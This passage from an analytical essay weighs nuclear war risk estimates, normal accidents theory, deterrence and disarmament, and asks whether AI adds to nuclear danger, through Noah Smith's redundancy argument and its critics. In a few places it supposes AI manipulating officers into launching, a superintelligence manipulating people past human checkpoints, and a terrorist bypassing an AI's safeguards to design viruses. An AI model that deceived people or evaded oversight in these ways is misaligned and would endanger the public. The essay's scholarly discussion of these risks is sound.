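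In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman borrows a method from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers use partial failures to estimate the risk of a disaster. Before the Concorde crash of 2000, the aircraft's tyres had often burst, and more than a tenth of the bursts had punctured a fuel tank, so an analyst could have seen the danger before anyone died. For nuclear war, Hellman relies most on one partial failure, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which is the only major crisis he counts in the 66 years from 1955.

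Hellman puts the risk of nuclear war at roughly 1% a year, with a range from a third of 1% to 3%. He gets there by first setting outer limits. He thinks 10% is too high because the world has survived for 66 years. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it would mean that the world could carry on for about a thousand years before a war became likely. At the past rate, there would be about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and he expects at least one of them to end in nuclear war.

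The upper limit is solid, since at 10% a year the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would have been about one in a thousand. The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and participants' estimates varied widely. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. With one such crisis every 66 years, that implies a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which implies less than 0.02%. Hellman has good reason to lean towards Kennedy's estimate. American officials did not know during the crisis that the Soviet submarines they were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons.

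Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the narrower probability that the United States or Russia launches because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause such a launch. In the main branch, a false alarm has to look serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers have to promote it to a missile attack conference, and the leader has to order a launch. Barrett and his colleagues gave each step a range of probabilities and used a computer to sample from the ranges 10,000 times. They took the frequency of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983.

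The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a warning only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

The weak point is the last steps of the tree, which have never happened in the records the study used, so nobody can measure how often they do. Barrett and colleagues instead used a standard statistical formula that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If something has had n chances to go wrong and never has, the formula gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). After ten harmless alarms, that is still one in 12, which seems high for a decision to start a nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high and that they left out many ways things could go wrong. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

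A third approach is to ask people to estimate the risk. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the press release, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (PR Newswire). If the risk is spread evenly over the 21 years, those answers come to about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

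| Estimate | Event | Yearly probability | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war from any cause | 1% (0.3–3%) | 39% (15–78%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) | 36% (1–97%) |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | about 0.25% | 12% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | about 0.05% | 2% |

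Only one of these estimates isolates the kind of danger the redundancy argument is about, and it mainly covers false alarms, not disloyal officers. The others include wars that a leader starts deliberately. The estimate for false alarms alone is higher than the specialists' estimate for all causes combined, which is odd even allowing for launches that would kill fewer than 10 million people. At least one of these two estimates is probably badly wrong.

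History can't settle which figure is right. The chance of 66 years without nuclear war is 94% if the annual probability p is 0.1% and 51% if p is 1%, so that record favours the lower figure by less than two to one. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody can yet check their skill on a rare event two decades away. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, mapped the scenarios in detail but declined to estimate the probability, because doing so would have needed more analysis than one paper could hold.

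A risk can be hard to measure without being negligible. Even the lowest estimate in the table, from the superforecasters, is about a one in 20 chance per century of an event that kills at least 10 million people.

### Can organisations handle nuclear weapons safely?

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives a reason to doubt that better management could drive p down far enough to make abolition unnecessary. The book grew out of his work on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In a complex system, as Perrow defined it, parts affect one another in ways that the operators did not foresee and may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. When a system is both, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however good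 the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. The two technologies he thought society should abandon were nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Scott Sagan tested this theory on the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control held a rival theory, that an organisation could run a hazardous operation almost without serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, provided backups, trained people constantly and learned from mistakes. Sagan found a long list of dangerous incidents in the US nuclear forces, even though their money, discipline and obvious reason to be careful made them look like a good case for the rival theory.

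Some of these dangers came from safety measures. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they would in an attack.

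Sagan also doubted that people would learn from mistakes. An officer who reports a near miss may end his career, and secrecy keeps the report from people elsewhere who could use it.

Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, replied to Sagan in a book they wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The book debates whether it is dangerous for more countries to get the bomb, but much of Waltz's reply also applies to existing arsenals. Waltz thought Sagan paid too much attention to organisations and too little to leaders. Organisations make mistakes, he argued, but leaders decide whether to go to war, and nuclear weapons make the consequences of war so obvious that even reckless leaders become cautious. He also argued that a country needs only a small force that can survive an attack, which is easier to look after than the huge Cold War arsenals. If a weapon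 did go off, he expected fear to make both sides stop. He could also point out that none of the incidents on Sagan's list had led to a nuclear explosion or a war.

Waltz's reply works best for accidents that give leaders time to think, such as a crash or a lost warhead, and badly for launch on warning. Fear of nuclear war is little help to a president who believes that one has already begun and has about seven minutes to respond. Sagan's argument is also incomplete, because Perrow's theory implies that accidents will keep happening but not how often. It supports a lasting p but doesn't establish whether p is 1% or 0.01%. Tight coupling is also partly a choice, because governments can restore some slack by taking their missiles off alert.

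In 2010 the two men debated abolition itself in the magazine *The National Interest*, with Sagan for it and Waltz against.

### Whether deterrence prevents something worse

Hardly anyone disputes that a nuclear war would be intolerable. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan kills up to a billion people because ash and dust block the sunlight that crops need. Defenders of nuclear weapons object that getting rid of them might bring back wars between great powers. Two world wars began between 1914 and 1939, and the great powers have not fought another since 1945. If fear of nuclear retaliation is part of the reason, abolition would reduce the risk of nuclear war but increase the risk of another conventional world war.

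A rough calculation shows how much then depends on p. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill a billion people and a conventional world war 70 million, about as many as the Second World War. One nuclear war is then as bad as about 14 conventional ones. Two world wars began in the first half of the twentieth century, a rate of about 4% a year. If nuclear weapons cut that rate to zero, they would be worth keeping as long as the yearly risk of nuclear war stayed below about 0.3%. Hellman's estimate of 1% is well above that threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.05% is well below it. The specialists' 0.25% is too close to the threshold for such rough figures to settle the question.

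These assumptions favour deterrence because they attribute the peace entirely to it. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the peace, since the great powers had already learned from the Second World War how destructive another world war would be. A nuclear war that ended civilisation would also be worse than its death toll suggests. But many possible nuclear wars would kill far fewer than a billion people, which raises the threshold.

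Abolitionists object to weighing deterrence against accidents because they think deterrence helps to cause the accidents. A threat to retaliate has to be believable, which is a large part of why governments keep missiles ready to fire within minutes. Planners have sometimes even wanted to look a little dangerous, and Hellman quotes a 1995 US Strategic Command paper advising that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed". A threat can also restrain only a government that is deciding whether to attack, so it doesn't prevent a faulty chip or a misread radar track.

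A few of the people who ran deterrence later agreed. General George Lee Butler, who commanded the American bombers and land-based missiles at the end of the Cold War, examined every target in the US war plan. In a 1999 speech reprinted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, he said that much of what he had taken on faith was wrong, enormously simplistic, "extraordinarily fragile, or simply morally intolerable".

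Still, we can't tell from any of this how many wars there would have been without the weapons. We have only one history, and it fits both Waltz's explanation and Mueller's. This is the biggest gap in the argument that the risk of accidents justifies abolition, and better evidence about accidents would not fill it.

### Rearmament and verification

People would still know how to build nuclear weapons after abolition. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a 2009 essay in *Daedalus* that a dozen or so countries would probably keep plans for rebuilding their weapons at short notice. He thought any serious crisis could set off a race to rebuild, and whoever finished first could threaten or attack the others before they caught up.

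The writer Jonathan Schell had offered an answer in *The Abolition* (1984). If every former nuclear power could rebuild, a cheat would have only a short advantage, so the ability to rebuild would deter cheating. Schell is more convincing than Schelling about accidents, because a country that needs weeks to assemble a weapon has plenty of time to discover that a warning was false. But Schelling's worry about a deliberate race to rearm in a crisis still holds, so even a disarmed world would have some risk of nuclear war. The claim that only elimination removes the risk is therefore too strong, though abolition might well carry less risk than the alternatives.

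Countries would also want proof that the others had disarmed. Warheads are small enough to hide in an ordinary building, and a government may not know exactly how much bomb material it has. In 2012 the US Energy Department reported a gap of 2.4 tonnes between the plutonium in its records since 1944 and the amount it could measure. Most of the gap is probably measurement error and residue in old equipment, but a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. Ten hidden warheads would matter far more if everyone else had none than they do while other countries have thousands.

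Abolitionists point out that inspectors have done similar work before. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and later let international inspectors go through its records. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty while inspectors from the other side watched. Both jobs were easier than global disarmament would be, because South Africa had a tiny arsenal and wanted to prove that it was gone, and missiles are harder to hide than warheads. These difficulties are a good argument for disarming in stages, but a much weaker one against large cuts now, when a few hidden warheads would change little.

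### How far safer procedures could go

The case for abolition looks strongest when the alternative is to change nothing. Governments could instead reduce the risk without disarming, and Barrett and colleagues used their model to estimate how much two such measures would help.

One measure is to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast. Their missiles would then take about as long to arrive as land-based ones, so leaders would have more time to find out that an alarm was false. If both the United States and Russia did this, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% a year to 0.3%, or to 0.5% if only one did. The other measure, proposed by Pavel Podvig, is to take missiles off alert part of the time, in secret, so that an enemy could never tell when to attack. If both countries did so half the time, the risk would fall to about 0.5%.

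On these figures, moving the submarines would reduce the risk over a century from about 60% to 26%. Other measures would probably do less. The specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected that "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear-armed state searches its own systems for ways an accidental launch could happen, would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%. The superforecasters expected 10%, according to an online summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

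Some of these steps don't require a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush unilaterally took US bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev soon announced similar steps.

Critics worry that lower alert levels would make a deliberate attack more tempting, or that both sides would rush to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis and frighten each other. It is also hard to check from outside whether a missile is on alert. A summary of the Barrett model by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) cautions against recommending either measure before studying its effect on deliberate war.

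Abolitionists, by contrast, object that such measures are too weak. A 26% risk per century is still very high, and a leader can quickly cancel most of these measures, probably during the kind of crisis in which they matter most. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, rejects the idea of managing the weapons responsibly. But people can support both abolition and safer procedures. The Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in July 2025 issued a declaration calling for disarmament, longer decision times, and a rule that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

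These measures weaken the argument from accidents to abolition but don't refute it. Since easier steps could remove some of the risk, the extra benefit of abolition is removing the risk that remains after them. That benefit has to outweigh the dangers of getting to zero and the harm from whatever wars deterrence prevents. Someone who accepts Hellman's estimate and doubts that deterrence kept the peace will reasonably conclude that it does, but someone who trusts the superforecasters and agrees with Waltz won't. The accident record supports ending launch on warning much more strongly than it supports abolition, because a country with submarines at sea can give up launch on warning and still retaliate. So the redundancy argument is right that the dangers in the previous section justify acting on the weapons, but they don't justify abolition without a further judgement about deterrence.

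### Disarmament in late 2026

Even people who find the case for abolition convincing can't expect it soon. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. The two countries now have no binding limits on these weapons for the first time since 1972. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the old limits. His administration wants a new agreement that includes China, but by December no negotiations had begun.

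The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference on 22 May without an agreed text, for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on criticising Iran's nuclear programme, while Iran wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the treaty's five nuclear-armed members for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Agreement might not have achieved much, since the final draft contained no specific or time-bound commitments to disarm, as the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* points out.

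Abolitionists have made more progress with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021 and bans possession as well as use. It has 75 parties, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it, which together make up a majority of the world's countries. At their first review conference, which closed on 4 December 2026, the parties adopted a declaration in which they called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). But the treaty binds only its members, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Some countries that rely on American nuclear protection, including Japan and South Korea, also oppose it, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

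The leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In 2022 the same three governments, with Britain and France, had also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The Arms Control Association called the new declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" and urged all five countries to freeze the size of their forces. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly warned in November that the total is likely to grow.

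## The argument that AI adds nothing

The economist and blogger Noah Smith gave one of the clearest versions of the redundancy argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and extermination by robots, and found no plausible way for a large language model to bring about any of them.

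### Smith's version

Smith argued that language models only talk, and only when a person prompts them. He therefore found it absurd to imagine one in charge of nuclear weapons. For one to cause a launch, an officer with the launch codes would have to ask it whether to fire and then obey the reply. He admitted that people do foolish things, but thought someone that foolish would be more likely to launch without asking. If a government did automate its launch decisions, he expected it to use an algorithm that worked on numbers. He thought that risk was worth worrying about but didn't think language models increased it.

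Smith accepted that the remaining possibility, a model talking people into a war, was conceivable, but pointed out that cults, drugs, despots and online trolls already lead people into self-destructive acts. If the safeguards on our most dangerous weapons can't withstand influences like these, he wrote, "we're going to kill ourselves at some point, LLMs or not". He concluded that effort should go into making command and control robust to "human craziness and error", not into slowing down AI.

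He made much the same argument about knowledge. A chatbot that correctly explains how to build a weapon must have learned the method from the web, books or papers, so a determined reader could have found it anyway. He also expected some warning, because a rogue chatbot would probably talk people into smaller mistakes first, such as putting all their money into one company's shares, and organisations would be on their guard by the time it tried anything worse. The history of nuclear false alarms only partly supports his point about warning. NORAD knew about its faulty computer after the alarm of 3 June 1980, but the same fault still sent bomber crews running to their aircraft three days later.

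Two readers objected in comments on the post that hardly anyone in AI safety expected the chatbots of 2023 to destroy the world. People in the field were worried about what the technology would become. Smith had partly allowed for this, since his argument covers only systems that talk, and he wrote that a future AI with general, human-like abilities might kill everyone.

Smith asked for stronger controls, not disarmament, but others who find the nuclear scenarios redundant want to abolish the weapons. Abolition would eliminate every way a nuclear war could start, including any that AI might create. But it won't happen soon, and governments may have good reasons to refuse it if deterrence prevents other wars. Better controls are much easier to get, but they leave some of the risk in place, and AI could add to it.

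### Versions about flawed AI and phishing

Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, published a related argument later in 2023 with Agüera y Arcas and two other colleagues. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* replied to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They thought it unlikely that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost every mental task, would turn on humanity and wipe it out.

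They took nuclear accidents much more seriously. If a government built AI into an autonomous nuclear strike system, unexpected behaviour by the AI could have drastic consequences. They considered this more likely with a flawed system than a brilliant one. Their example was the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs whenever a fixed list of conditions is met. They wrote that autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be dangerous "with or without superintelligent AI".

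Richards and his colleagues were making a different point from Smith's "LLMs or not", though the two sound alike. They meant that AI can create a nuclear danger without being superintelligent, whereas Smith meant that the danger exists without language models. Their argument is therefore a reason to keep AI away from launch decisions, and they expected everyone to agree that autonomous AI has no place in the nuclear chain of command. People who quote them to show that AI adds nothing to nuclear risk have misread them.

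Richards and colleagues came closer to Smith when they discussed manipulation. An AI might trick people into firing weapons, and they recommended treating this like phishing, by training the people who might fall for it and using software to help detect it. They saw little practical use in guessing at a superintelligence's tactics. They reasoned similarly about climate change, arguing that the world needs clean power "regardless of AI".

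Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, developed the comparison with phishing into a general policy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, so restricting the model would either block legitimate uses or fail to stop attackers. Defences developed to stop human attackers work better, including filters that catch suspicious emails, browsers that block harmful websites and training for staff. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also from the Knight Institute, argued that general defences help whether or not a threat comes from AI, while restrictions on AI rely on a single chokepoint, which one technical advance that made models cheaper to train could bypass.

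Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside, but their reasoning applies easily to a phishing email sent to a missile contractor. The contractor needs good email filters and the missiles need a separate network, whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Much the same applies to sabotage and insiders. Activists cut through the fences and reached the uranium store at Y-12 without AI, and John Walker sold the Navy's codes decades before chatbots existed.

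None of this shows that AI leaves the danger unchanged, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does. They expect AI to help defenders as well as attackers, but they warn that it might upset the balance between the two for a while and put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. Their claim is about where to put the defences, and they want governments to adapt and strengthen the old ones, which would make little sense if the threat were staying the same.

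### The premises and what follows from them

Smith's argument, extended to cover intrusion, sabotage and insiders, has six premises:

1. People can already bring about a nuclear war through mistakes, computer intrusion, sabotage or misuse of their access, without any help from AI.
2. AI could contribute to a nuclear war only in those same ways.
3. AI would not make any of them more likely to end in war.
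4. The existing danger is reason enough to act on the weapons, by eliminating them or by controlling them better.
5. Acting on the weapons would also remove whatever nuclear danger AI brings.
6. If acting on the weapons would remove a danger, that danger gives no reason to act on anything else.

People use these premises to support three different conclusions, which are easy to confuse.

| Conclusion | Premises it depends on |
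|---|---|
| AI adds no new reason to disarm | 1 and 2 |
| AI adds no weight to the existing reason | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Nuclear scenarios give no reason to act on AI | 1, 2 and 3, or else 4, 5 and 6 |

The claim that AI adds no new reason to disarm is modest. If a chatbot helps someone deceive a missile officer, the reason to get rid of the missiles is still that officers can be deceived, and that would be true even if AI made such deceptions ten times as common. Counterexamples are also hard to think of, because "mistakes" is such a broad category that it would include a badly designed AI misreading radar data.

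The claim that AI adds no weight goes much further, because it requires AI to leave every one of these dangers unchanged. Smith showed that people already talk each other into terrible things, but he gave no evidence that this would happen no more often when everyone can consult a tireless and fluent AI. The 2011 phishing attack on Oak Ridge is limited in the same way. It shows that some staff would click on a fake email that a human wrote, but not how many more would click on a better one.

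Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, rejects this claim in his essay for AI Frontiers, though he agrees with Smith that no government will let a machine decide on nuclear war. He argues that AI could already be making people more likely to choose war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

Someone could conclude that nuclear scenarios give no reason to act on AI for either of two reasons. The first is that AI adds no nuclear danger. The second is that AI may add some danger, but dealing with the weapons themselves would remove it. The second argument appeals to people who favour disarmament, because no AI could start a nuclear war if there were no nuclear weapons.

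Disarmament would remove the danger, but none of the nuclear-armed states is about to disarm. Anyone deciding today what an AI system should be allowed to do therefore has to assume that the weapons will be there for years, even though governments ought to have eliminated them.

The argument also requires the critic to be both pessimistic and optimistic about the same institutions. The critic cites sleeping missile officers, skipped checks and guards who mistook hammering for maintenance work as evidence that the existing danger is severe. But to conclude that AI can be left alone, the critic must expect those institutions to secure the weapons properly, or the governments above them to agree to eliminate the weapons. This isn't a contradiction, since organisations sometimes reform after a scandal. Still, the worse the critic thinks the safeguards are, the less sensible it seems to rely only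 on repairing them.

### The same step in another argument

A group of philosophers has examined a very similar argument about AI in general. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected objections to AI extinction scenarios from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rewrote them as formal arguments. They call one of them the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limitations such as poor reasoning, carelessness and selfishness, in groups as well as individuals. Put simply, its five steps are:

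1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway, whatever the existential risk from AI.
5. If people can reduce the risk in that way and have good reasons to do so anyway, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

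The conclusion is that there is little need to spend those resources. If we replace "human frailty" with "badly secured nuclear weapons" and limit the argument to nuclear war, we get something very close to the redundancy argument.

The nuclear version of the argument has a stronger first step, because a nuclear war does require nuclear weapons. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human frailty is necessary for every AI disaster. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty, but on that definition every harm from any technology comes down to frailty, and the claim no longer identifies what to fix. The case for abolition avoids this problem because it specifies what to eliminate.

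The same complaint applies more strongly to Smith's remedy. If a chatbot helped cause a nuclear war, one could always say afterwards that the controls had not been robust enough. That would be true, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide beforehand which controls to strengthen, or against what.

Swoboda and his colleagues object mainly to the last step, because a good reason to fix one thing does not show that there is no reason to fix another. A critic would have to explain why people can't do both. The critic might say that doing both costs too much, but the philosophers reply that someone would have to show this. In the nuclear case that claim looks doubtful, at least for modest measures. The Air Force can improve its email filters while an AI company tries to stop criminals from misusing its model, since the two efforts have different staff and budgets.

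Richards and his colleagues offer a reason why doing both might be hard. Governments pass only so many laws each year, researchers have limited time, and the public can attend to only a few problems at once. They fear that making extinction from AI a global priority would draw attention away from other dangers, including nuclear war. Swoboda and his colleagues examined a related worry, that talk of extinction crowds out concern about the harm AI does now. They found that interest in those harms had held steady or grown, and that politicians had kept passing laws about problems such as deepfakes. That evidence doesn't cover nuclear policy, where attention could still be a constraint, but it suggests that critics shouldn't simply assume that it is.

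Sometimes repairing the weapons system can't be separated from studying AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants safeguards that would prevent anyone from using generative AI to imitate an order to launch an attack. These safeguards would be part of the weapons system, so they are the kind of repair that Smith recommends, but an engineer would have to study what AI can imitate to design them. Swoboda and his colleagues make the same point about frailty, arguing that finding out which weaknesses matter most may require close study of the disaster scenarios that the critics wanted to set aside.

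A further disagreement is over whether people could intervene. Richards and his colleagues describe AI control of weapons of mass destruction as a checkpoint at which people could notice the danger and stop. Swoboda and his colleagues answer that a superintelligent system might manipulate people or computers to get past it. That may be right about superintelligence, but it is no objection to what Richards and his colleagues say about flawed AI, because a defence ministry can decide not to install a mediocre system in its command centre.

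### Bad wiring and a can of petrol

Suppose an electrician finds wiring in an old house that could start a fire. The owner should replace it whether or not there is a can of petrol in the cellar, though the cellar would still be a bad place to keep petrol.

The decision to rewire is *overdetermined*, which means that the owner has more reason for it than the decision requires. Taking away one of the reasons would leave the decision unchanged, but that doesn't make the reason worthless. The petrol would make a fire worse, so it is a reason to call the electrician this week instead of next spring. It is also a reason to move the petrol, especially if the electrician can't come until next spring.

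The comparison makes the case for acting on AI look stronger than it is. Moving a can of petrol takes five minutes and the owner loses nothing, while slowing down AI would mean giving up or delaying things that people value. A critic can therefore accept everything about the house and still say that AI adds too little nuclear danger to justify restrictions that require large sacrifices. That position is reasonable, but it depends on how much danger AI adds and how much people would lose under the restrictions, and neither can be worked out from the fact that the weapons are dangerous anyway. Some measures would also require little sacrifice, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch.

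The claim that AI makes no difference to the case for disarmament is most plausible for people who have already made up their minds. Someone who finds the case for abolition conclusive will not reconsider because of AI. Many others are torn, because they take nuclear accidents seriously but suspect that deterrence has prevented wars. For them the arguments may be close to balanced, and a modest extra danger could tip them towards abolition.

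### Parke's further layer of risk

The campaigner Melissa Parke supports abolishing nuclear weapons regardless of AI, but she still cites the risks of AI when arguing for abolition. In Project Syndicate in November 2023, she described AI in nuclear weapons systems as "another layer of risk" on top of a danger that was already unacceptable. She wanted governments to keep AI out of these systems and to eliminate the weapons.

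She therefore agrees with the redundancy argument that the existing danger is enough to justify abolition, but rejects the idea that this makes AI irrelevant. She wants nuclear weapons abolished and AI kept out of them in the meantime. Her position is consistent, and it has a practical advantage over the redundancy argument, because keeping AI out would still do some good if abolition took another fifty years.

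She argues that people are bad at supervising automatic systems and that it is hard to see how machine learning reaches its results, so officers might not notice that a system had gone wrong. Better AI analysis of satellite data could also make missile submarines easier to find, and a government that feared losing its submarines might use its weapons early. These worries have little to do with chatbots, and Smith could accept them without revising what he wrote about chatbots in 2023, since he too thought that an algorithm in charge of nuclear weapons would be worth worrying about.

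They do disagree about the remedy. Smith wants better command and control, while Parke calls spending on "safe" or "secure" arsenals "fundamentally futile". She goes too far, since giving leaders more time to check a warning, for example, would probably prevent some mistaken launches. Her view also makes it more urgent to keep AI out of nuclear systems, because if nothing can make the weapons safer, any danger AI adds will last until they are gone.

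### Smith's change of mind

In *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025), Smith was still not very afraid that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Early the next year he told his readers that he had become much more worried about catastrophe from AI. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he explained what he had got wrong in his 2023 article.

Smith withdrew the premise that language models only talk. He still thought his argument was right about chatbots, and said his mistake was to apply it to "LLMs" in general. A chatbot is one way of using a language model. The same kind of model can write computer code, because code is also a language, and by 2026 it could carry out long programming tasks with nobody directing each step. Smith admitted that he probably should have seen this coming.

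His greatest fear is now engineered viruses. He imagines a terrorist who bypasses an AI system's safeguards, has it design extremely deadly viruses, and uses it to take over automated laboratories that can make them. He also worries, though less, that people will forget how to maintain the software in farm machinery, so that a failure or an attack could cause mass starvation. He thinks an army of robots is still a long way off. Nuclear war, which came first on his list in 2023, is not among his new worries.

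Smith explained the change further in an interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, where he put the chance that AI causes extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%, roughly ten times his earlier figure. The number deserves little weight, because he reached it partly by arguing with several AI models, whose estimates started at 1.5% and rose when he pressed them, and partly by noticing that one cluster of forecasters was also near 10%.

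Smith told Shapira that today's nuclear arsenals could not bring down civilisation. He would be surprised if firing every weapon killed more than 150 million people, and he dismissed the idea of a nuclear winter. Parke, by contrast, wrote in her Project Syndicate article that climate changes after even a regional nuclear war would threaten billions of people with starvation. Smith thinks nuclear war would be less destructive than a virus, which gives him a separate reason for leaving it off his list. He has neither repeated nor withdrawn his argument about command and control.

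That argument is weaker without the premise Smith gave up. In 2023 a language model could affect nuclear weapons only by influencing a person, so Smith could treat it as one more bad influence among many. A model that writes and runs its own code might also break into computers. Intrusion is an old danger too, so AI may still open no new path to nuclear war. But we can't judge from Smith's examples of cults and despots how much better such a model would make an attacker at intrusion.

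Smith's new fear also conflicts with his earlier reasoning about biological weapons. In 2023 he wrote that if anyone would release such a weapon for money, some zealot would eventually pay them to do it, so disaster would come with or without AI. His 2026 scenario involves the same kind of zealot, but AI now supplies the skill. Smith cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Doing well on a test is different from carrying out an attack, but a system that outscores experts on practical problems does more than the search engine he had compared AI to.

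Nuclear weapons differ from viruses here because the warheads already exist, and an attacker mainly lacks access to them. Expert answers to technical questions would not give a missile officer the codes in a president's order or persuade a second officer to turn the other key.

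## How to measure what AI adds to an existing risk

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1% without AI and 1.2% with it, the marginal risk of AI is 0.2 percentage points a year. Critics who think AI doesn't make existing dangers worse are claiming this number is zero. Nobody has measured it, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on.

### Marginal risk in AI policy

The idea became common in AI policy through a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's supervision. People who wanted to restrict these models pointed to the harm criminals could do with them. Defenders replied that criminals could already do much of that harm with search engines or with models that companies offer online.

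Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned that reply into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an analyst first specifies the threat, then works out what risk and defences already exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of extra risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

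Kapoor and his colleagues found that open models added little risk when people used them to look for security flaws in software, partly because defenders could use them too. They found that open models added considerable risk when people used them to make fake intimate images of real people, and that there was no easy defence. The finding about security flaws describes the models of early 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

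The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, adopted the same measure in July 2024. Its central question was whether to make policy for open models specifically or to act on the underlying risks more broadly. Critics who would rather act on nuclear weapons than restrict AI raise much the same question. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open models at that time. The agency admitted that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

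Most of the later criticism is about the baseline, meaning the situation without the technology. Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers also compare their models with human performance, their own earlier models and their competitors' models.

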